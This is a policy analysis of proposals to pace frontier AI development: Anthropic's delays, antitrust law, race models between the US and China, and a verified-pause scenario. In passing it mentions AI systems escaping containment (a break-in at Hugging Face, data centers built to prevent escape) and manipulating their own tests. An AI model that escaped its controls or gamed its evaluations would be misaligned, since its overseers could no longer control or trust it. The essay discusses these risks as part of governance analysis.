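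In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the systems that screen for misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from capability work to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months.

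Amodei asks Congress for much more than this. He wants companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen that period substantially. He would also bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match. Companies would have to assess risks before each major training run, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators.

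| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Under way |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic | Announced as an experiment |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Begun |
| Outside auditor and internal safety team | Six signers of the accord | Promised by December 31 |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Leading US developers | Proposed for law |
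| No training above set capability levels without matching safety | Leading US developers | Proposed for law |
| Common limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies | Proposed |

Each company could abandon the measures in the first four rows without breaking any law written to slow AI. The laws that do bind AI companies require transparency. California, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

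### Did the frontier slow down?

The public record shows no slowdown through the end of November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. On November 18, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's large gains to self-improvement.

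The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, supports the same conclusion. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, and that this was ahead of the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take a little over four months.

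METR reviewed Anthropic's company data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, Anthropic could stop all capability work for six weeks of a year and still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in the year before. Anthropic's delay affects only pretraining, so other work on capabilities can continue.

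It is too early to tell from this evidence what the November measures will achieve. A model that begins pretraining in January instead of November won't reach the public until months after January. Even then, six weeks of progress at the old trend amounts to only 1.6 points on Epoch's index, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary unevenness of releases. Development might also have gone even faster if the model had not been shelved and the staff had not been transferred.

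OpenAI's shelved model is the clearest case of a company holding something back. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But the public had GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so the gap was weeks rather than months. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily delay development, since a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. Amodei's waiting period therefore covers research use as well as sales.

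The effect of one company's delay on the frontier depends on its lead. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, the frontier moves six weeks later, but if it is only two weeks ahead, a rival overtakes it and the frontier is delayed by at most two weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Epoch reported on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 on its index, so Anthropic's delay may set Anthropic back considerably while barely slowing the frontier, unless the others slow down too. Unreleased models could change this estimate, since a company's real lead may be larger or smaller than its public one.

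### Why competitors can't simply agree

Amodei notes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from making deals at their customers' expense. In September, consumers brought an antitrust suit over the slowdown.

Such a suit would normally rest on Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output as one of the worst offenses, and often refuse to hear any justification. An agreement to delay better models looks similar, because customers would wait longer for them than they would under competition. Customers who win can collect three times their losses.

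The closest precedent is probably a 1969 case in which the US government accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. They had allegedly slowed a technology that made their product cleaner, whereas AI companies would be slowing one they consider dangerous. But a good motive may not help much. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said led to unsafe buildings by encouraging low bids. The court held that nobody may defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

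Consumers would still have difficulty winning. They would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar behavior alone does not prove one. Anthropic announced its delay as its own decision and says it will go ahead whatever others do. It is also generally legal for companies to lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition, and the petition asked for government action. Finally, consumers would have to show that they lost something, which is hard to do for a period when companies released better models every few weeks.

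The threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from coordinating even if the suit would fail. A lawyer who sees a small chance of enormous damages will advise a company not to discuss training schedules with its rivals, even though companies in an assurance game need those discussions to be confident that the others will slow down too.

Companies have several lawful ways to discuss a slowdown. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, though a favorable answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give participants a defense against antitrust claims, as it did during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption for safety agreements, or impose its own limit on AI development, which would make an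 agreement unnecessary. An exemption would need to be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily start discussing what to charge.

### Are the steps too small?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour, when he thinks the driver should stop. After Amodei's second essay, he thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, a 14-day wait for each would total only 84 days.

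Even 84 days is optimistic, as Häggström says, because it assumes that no progress happens during the wait. Anthropic can go on using its previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days costs only *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days:

| Length of wait | New model makes research 1.2 times as fast | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
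| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

Six waits of 14 days would therefore delay development by two to six weeks in these examples. Six waits of 90 days would delay it by three to nine months, still short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. A wait also gives evaluators time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it helps build the next one. The value of that time depends on whether they can find a serious problem in two weeks, and whether the company would then keep the model out of research for longer.

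The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the steps. Amodei says that Anthropic competes at the frontier to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that it is a bad tradeoff if even the best safety practices are "still woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that leading the field also accelerates it, and that a company can set an example without being in front, though less effectively. The two agree that complying with a federal AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm, and that states should remain free to pass stricter rules for frontier AI.

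More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared a few days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Häggström wants companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. Amodei replies that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could do so. He also thinks stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

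They disagree about the danger and about what one company would achieve by stopping alone. The direct effect would be small, because the frontier would lose at most Anthropic's lead. Anthropic would also lose its influence over what happened next. The case for stopping therefore depends on how other people would react. Giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be a much more believable warning than an essay. It might persuade Congress to act, or it might lead investors to put their money into the remaining companies. Nobody has tried it, and the modest steps of 2026 are little evidence of which would happen.

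### Who should set the pace, and who gains from it?

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to letting companies set the pace. Companies answer to their shareholders, but the risk falls on everyone. A company that sets its own limit can remove it when it becomes expensive. The public seems to want more than the companies have offered. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

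Amodei's proposals partly answer this objection, since he asks Congress to set the rules and would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period. But he is also helping to draft those rules, much as the biologists at Asilomar drafted theirs. Until Congress acts, AI companies will probably face no limits except the ones they choose. The objection is therefore a better argument for replacing voluntary steps with law than for opposing those steps.

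A more suspicious view is that calls to slow down serve the market leaders. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic issued its June call days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Amodei of seeking strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the November delay was announced. One day's trading is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price, but it suggests that a short delay need not hurt a company's standing with its shareholders.

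Some rules favor the leading companies and others restrict them. A waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities mostly restricts whoever is in front, and gives followers time to catch up. Compulsory tests and audits favor the leaders if they cost every company about the same, because a large company can afford them more easily. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep, directly hold back Chinese competitors. A rule that benefits a company may still be a good one. DuPont could expect to sell the replacements for CFCs, but the ozone layer still needed protection.

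### Is slowing down needless or harmful?

Some people think the industry needs no slowdown. Trump vowed on the day of the accord not to "stifle" AI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that trust and innovation do not conflict. A company can have both if its safety work can keep up with faster development. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against this, because OpenAI's safeguards failed to contain models the company was testing. But the break-in might show only that OpenAI needed better safeguards and could build them without slowing down.

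The stronger objection is that people would die because of the delay. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-week delay in that benefit would lead to nearly 700,000 more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 12,000. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that researchers would learn nothing in the extra time, should oppose even a short delay, while someone who thinks the risk is several percent could accept a much longer one.

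Delaying the training of a general model would not necessarily delay medical progress by the same amount. Doctors and biologists can keep using existing models, and clinical trials often take longer than any pause the companies have discussed.

### Could a few leaders just agree?

Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, argues that a few leaders could coordinate easily. Only a small group of people decides how fast frontier AI advances, and many of them met on September 29. Most of them know each other, and several have said they are worried. In the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace also pointed out that people have often held back valuable technologies, including recombinant DNA.

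A deal is easier to reach among fewer companies. If each company independently had a 90% chance of accepting, all would accept 53% of the time with six companies and 73% of the time with three. The chances are much better in an assurance game, where one frank conversation could get everyone to agree. The petition's signers describe competitive pressure in a way that fits such a game.

But a meeting can't settle a disagreement about the danger, and one unworried company is enough to make the rest race. The accord is weak evidence on this point because it didn't call for any company to slow down. A better test would be for each company to say what it would do if all the others agreed to the 60- to 90-day wait, either in public or to a government that could lawfully pass the answer on.

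A pact among American companies would also last only as long as their lead over everyone else. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese would catch up within a year. If both had been moving at the same speed and the Americans, with a six-month lead, slowed to half that speed while the Chinese did not slow down, the Chinese would catch up in about a year.

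## Whether the United States and China would choose to slow AI

American companies could slow down for longer if Chinese developers slowed down too, but that would probably require an agreement between the two governments. Nobody could force either government to keep the agreement, so it would have to serve each country's interest.

### Knowing too much about a rival

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the first formal models of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care, so if the winner's care is 0.7, the chance is 30%.

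In the model, more teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's care level can't exceed its lead, or the other team could overtake it by taking no care at all. A lead of 0.2 then means an 80% chance of disaster. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

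The United States and China are fairly closely matched and know a good deal about each other's public AI systems, which is dangerous in this model. But the model doesn't include agreements. A country might become more careful if it learns that its rival is keeping a promise, even if learning about the rival's progress makes it less careful.

### A model in which pausing can pay

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Critics answered that each country would do better by racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the institute, reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest.

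In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. Four quantities matter:

- The capability gap, Δ, makes the leader more likely to win.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe is for both states, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
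- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, makes both a lead and a burst of speed count for less.

If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it pauses and wins, there is none. So a pause in this model is not a permanent stop, because one of the states still builds superintelligence in the end. Let *s* be a state's own safety level and *s*′ its rival's, each equal to 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. The state's expected payoff is

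P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*]

With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.2, two equally capable states each win half the time if they both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.2)), or 68%.

Now let *C* be 1.5. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5), or 0.42. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15 × 1.5, or 0.17, and racing is worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5, or 0.20. Each state does best to copy the other. Other values of *C* give different games:

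| *C* | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Do what the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is an assurance game. The game changes from one to the other at a *C* of about 0.76, and at about 2.16 pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Within the assurance game, the trust a state needs in order to pause falls quickly as *C* rises, from about 70% confidence that its rival will pause when *C* is 1 to 30% when *C* is 1.5.

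Roussel and colleagues describe four outcomes. Both states race in Preemption, both pause in Safe Harmony, and the result depends on confidence in Trust. The fourth, Subversion, can occur only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both raced or both paused, and *C* is 1. The leader then does best to pause even if the other state races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The trailing state does best to race even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%.

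### How much depends on the assumptions

With *W* at 1, losing safely is worth 0, so *C* is how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, relative to how much better victory is than defeat. To someone who pictures the catastrophe as human extinction, 2.16 seems a low threshold. But a leader who thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction has a *C* close to 0 and will race.

Roussel and colleagues judged the risk to be 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys asked about advanced AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how much a pause would lower the risk. The model also ties risk to speed. If a state could get the same boost from racing at a risk of only 5%, equal states would match each other's pause only if *C* exceeded 4.3, and would pause regardless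 of what the other did only if *C* exceeded 9.6.

The model also favors pausing because it assumes that a pause removes the whole risk. Suppose a pause left a 5% risk and nothing else changed. With *C* at 1.5, a mutual pause and racing alone would each be worth about 0.40, so a state would have almost no reason to keep to the agreement. The case for a moratorium therefore depends on what researchers could achieve during one.

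Treating the race as a two-player game is a reasonable simplification for now, since the United States and China have most of the necessary chips and talent. More racers would probably make a pause harder to sustain. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, five teams that knew nothing about their own or each other's capability would each choose a care level of 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%, compared with 50% for two teams. Governments also aren't single players. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick gain to a policy that pays off later.

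States could also pace development rather than race or pause, and Roussel and colleagues expect this to be the best choice under some narrow conditions. A real race takes years, so a state could pause for as long as the extra safety was worth more than the chance to get ahead.

The assumption that both states view the danger the same way may matter most, because one unworried state can lead both to race. If the United States has a *C* of 0.5, China will pause only if its own *C* is above about 2.16.

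Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more worried about AI. They cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and that year's summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Public concern and new safety institutes do not show how the decision-maker weighs a catastrophe against losing to China.

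### A prisoner's dilemma, or not

Because small changes in *C* change the game, people can agree on the logic of the race and still disagree about which game it is. Those who see a prisoner's dilemma stress what a state would lose by stopping. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with investments of over $53 billion. This is a good argument against stopping alone but a weaker one against stopping together, because a Chinese company that expects American companies to race has the same reason to race.

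In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe the AI race as a trust problem and argue that racing raises the risk of both a great-power war and a loss of control over AI. If they are right, each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, and the obstacle is doubt about whether the other side will hold back. That conclusion depends on how accurate the estimate of the danger is. It also does little to help a state that restrains itself and then finds that its rival has not.

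Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute a different assumption, that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage. They continue the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, leaving that enemy unable to retaliate. Others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Spies might also steal the winner's technology before it could be used, and new ideas take time to get through procurement and production.

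In Roussel's model, this is a dispute about *W*. If losing safely is worth half as much as winning, each of two equal states will pause if the other does, at any *C* above zero. Each will pause even if the other races once *C* exceeds about 0.58, while the threshold is 2.16 when the winner takes all.

But governments act on their beliefs about *W*, right or wrong. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quicker to attack in a crisis. They count war among three dangers of racing, along with the United States losing the race and humanity losing control of the AI. They also write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", so an American push to get there first could lead China to start racing.

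### What the two governments said in 2026

Beijing's first response to the calls for a slowdown was hostile. On September 14, two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese version refers to spreading "threat narratives".

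Guo sounded more open the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to a new version of China's framework for AI safety and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He added that no country or company could find an effective solution alone.

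These answers are poor evidence of whether China would accept an equal slowdown, because nobody had offered one. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei had also called on the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. A government can reject that combination and still prefer mutual restraint to a race. Less than a week earlier, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to American accusations that Chinese companies copy US technology. According to Xinhua, Mao told the United States not to smear China and said the two countries, as major AI powers, should cooperate more.

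Xi Jinping then visited Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

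None of this limits development. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that AI should remain "under human control". Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). That promise was easier to make because neither country gave up anything it was selling or planning to build.

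An incident channel is most useful in an assurance game and would do nothing to stop the race in a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI system developed in one country attacks computers in the other, a quick explanation could keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Honest accident reports might also bring the two governments' views of the danger closer together. But a report reveals something about the model that caused the accident, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that such information can make a race more dangerous.

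Trump's statements fit a low *C* and a high *W*. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that the president has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." If these statements reflect what Trump would do, the model predicts the United States will race even if China offers to pause. They may be partly a bargaining position, since a negotiator gains little by sounding eager to stop.

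China's position is harder to read. On December 8 a reporter asked whether China would join in slowing AI, after Amodei said he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) reports that Mao Ning had "noted" the remarks and repeated that countries should guard against loss of control and work through the United Nations. Mao neither accepted nor rejected the idea. The answer could fit either a government waiting for a serious offer or one that wants to appear responsible while it catches up.

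Some Chinese insiders distrust great-power arms control. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an op-ed republished by QOSHE, describes a conversation in Beijing in which the American author brought up US-Soviet nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The Soviet Union collapsed for many other reasons, but the remark suggests a fear that an agreement to slow AI could help the United States stay ahead.

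### Trade pressure and permanent second place

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that would put it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

An equal freeze would favor whoever is ahead, since both sides stop where they are. In the Subversion example, the state that is behind gets 0.27 from a mutual pause and 0.31 from racing while the leader pauses. It gains 0.04 by refusing, so a trade penalty worth more than that, similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, would make it accept. But on this scale 1 is the value of winning a race for world supremacy, and even 0.04 of that might be more than China would lose if all its trade with the United States stopped.

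Better terms for the state that is behind could replace some of the pressure. Suppose the deal let that state narrow the gap until it had a 43% chance of winning. It would then have no reason to cheat, even without a penalty. The leader's payoff would be 0.57, down from 0.73 under an equal freeze but above the 0.50 it would get by pausing alone while the other raced. So if the leader gives up part of its lead, there may be a deal that both states prefer to no deal.

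The United States may also have less leverage than the proposal requires. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and by December it had approved the sale of an even better chip (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump seemed to have received nothing from China in return, and that China was determined to make its own chips whatever the United States sold. China can also put pressure on the United States. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change in American policy to fear of trade disruption, and at the September summit the United States was still asking China for more reliable supplies of rare earths.

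As of early December 2026, Washington had not settled on a policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two options, trading controls away in deals with China or enforcing them strictly, and calls something in between more likely. A threat to restrict trade is less believable from a government that recently lifted similar restrictions in exchange for a share of the revenue. But a government willing to trade controls away could also offer to lift them as a reward for restraint.

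The greatest risk is that pressure makes China more suspicious. A threat works only if China believes the United States will drop it once China complies. If Chinese leaders expect restrictions either way, they gain nothing by complying. They also have more reason to build their own chips, which reduces American leverage later. Pressure can also make losing the race look worse. Roussel and colleagues include hostility in *W*. In the example with equal states, raising *W* from 0.5 to 1 means *C* must exceed 0.76 before either state will match a pause.

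A deal could also specify when to stop instead of who stays ahead. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research on its own or making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate its tests. If the signs showed that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, certain kinds of development would slow or stop. The two governments would need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, not on privacy, censorship or military use.

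Such a rule might also ease the problem of second place. If the limit were a fixed level of capability, the leading country would reach it first and wait for the other to catch up. China would have less reason to fear a permanent American lead, but the United States would have to give up much of its lead and trust China to stop at the same point.

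## A verified pause in AI: what it would gain and how long it could hold

The most detailed proposal for an American-Chinese limit on AI is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario includes a restart because the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready.

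In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says it gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if that happens, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### What Plan A would require

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them. The governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would watch the factories. Investigators would trace older chips through sales records, and the AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", that the other country may audit.

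Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek could still train and sell models, but only in these data centers and only below a ceiling on capability. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Other countries would join in exchange for access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

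The limit on AI capabilities would stop rising in 2035, at the level of AI that matches or beats top human experts in every field. People would keep using such AI during the pause. Huge numbers of these systems would work on alignment inside data centers designed to keep them from escaping.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a stricter agreement than Plan A, which would let AI become far more capable before halting development. Their agreement would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until development can proceed safely, while letting people keep today's safe applications.

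The starting date may be too late. If the group's latest forecast is right, AI will replace human AI researchers two years before the agreement begins. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One rule could limit research and training to 20% of a company's compute, down from perhaps half today. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers copy many American ideas.

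### Why waiting can lower the risk or raise it

A pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the total risk, and Gan has a formula for this. The hazard rate at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · d*F*/d*t*] · exp(−*S*)

*F* measures capability, from 0 for AI that automates machine-learning engineering to 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term is the danger of using AI of that capability, a danger that builds up month by month, and the second is the danger of training a stronger model. *S* is safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 essay, credits Bostrom with the distinction between the two dangers.

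In Gan's example, a year of ordinary safety research adds 1.03 to *S*. This multiplies every later danger by exp(−1.03), or about 0.36.

Slower development makes the step to a stronger model safer only if developers use the extra time for safety research. If they take twice as long over the same step, the second term is half as large but lasts twice as long, so it adds the same total danger. People also spend more months at each level of capability, so more of the danger from the first term builds up.

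In Gan's scenario of 18 months at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe, the effects of a one-year pause with compute frozen would depend heavily on when it came. The middle columns show the total hazard that builds up, *H*, which corresponds to a chance of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−*H*).

| Start of the one-year pause | Before | During | After | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | – | 75% |
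| *F* = 0, at the beginning | 0 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 40% |
| *F* = 0.5, after 15 months | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 67% |
| *F* = 0.75, after 17 months | 0.73 | 1.37 | 0.23 | 90% |

An early pause adds little risk because the AI in use at that point is not yet very dangerous. Even if researchers learned nothing during a year-long pause, pausing at the beginning would raise the risk only from 75% to about 76%. A late pause would add more risk because people would spend that year living with AI that is already very dangerous.

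Plan A pauses at the top of Gan's scale. If developers reached that level at full speed, with only 18 months of safety research, a five-year pause would almost certainly end in catastrophe under this formula. After six years of safety research at the same rate, from 2029 to 2035, the same pause would carry a risk of about 6%. This rough extrapolation leaves out the guarded data centers, which might make the AI less dangerous to keep. But it suggests that the 2035 pause would be tolerable only because slower development had allowed more safety research first.

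### When only one country slows down

Gan also models a follower that starts six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. Some rules that make the leader's AI safer raise that figure. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's AI alone from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk to 97%. A rule that researchers may use only models some months old lowers the leader's risk to 68% and raises the global risk to 87%. The second rule resembles the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose.

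Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and two countries have extremely dangerous AI at the same time. A steady limit works better, and the global risk falls to 41% if the leader devotes 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout.

A mutual pause lets both countries do safety research without either falling behind. In the model, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the global risk to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7% and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the top level, perhaps because its AI can protect the world from the other's. If the danger instead lasts until the second country also reaches that level, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79%, compared with 99% for a race. Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on whether the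 first country to finish could end the danger from the second.

### The compute that piles up

During a pause, companies can keep building data centers. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of compute to dry wood stored in a city that fears a fire. Plan A holds back software from about 2030, but the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Runaway progress that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

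Plan A would make the new compute easy to destroy. The United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them with little loss of life. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If the deal broke down, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had before it.

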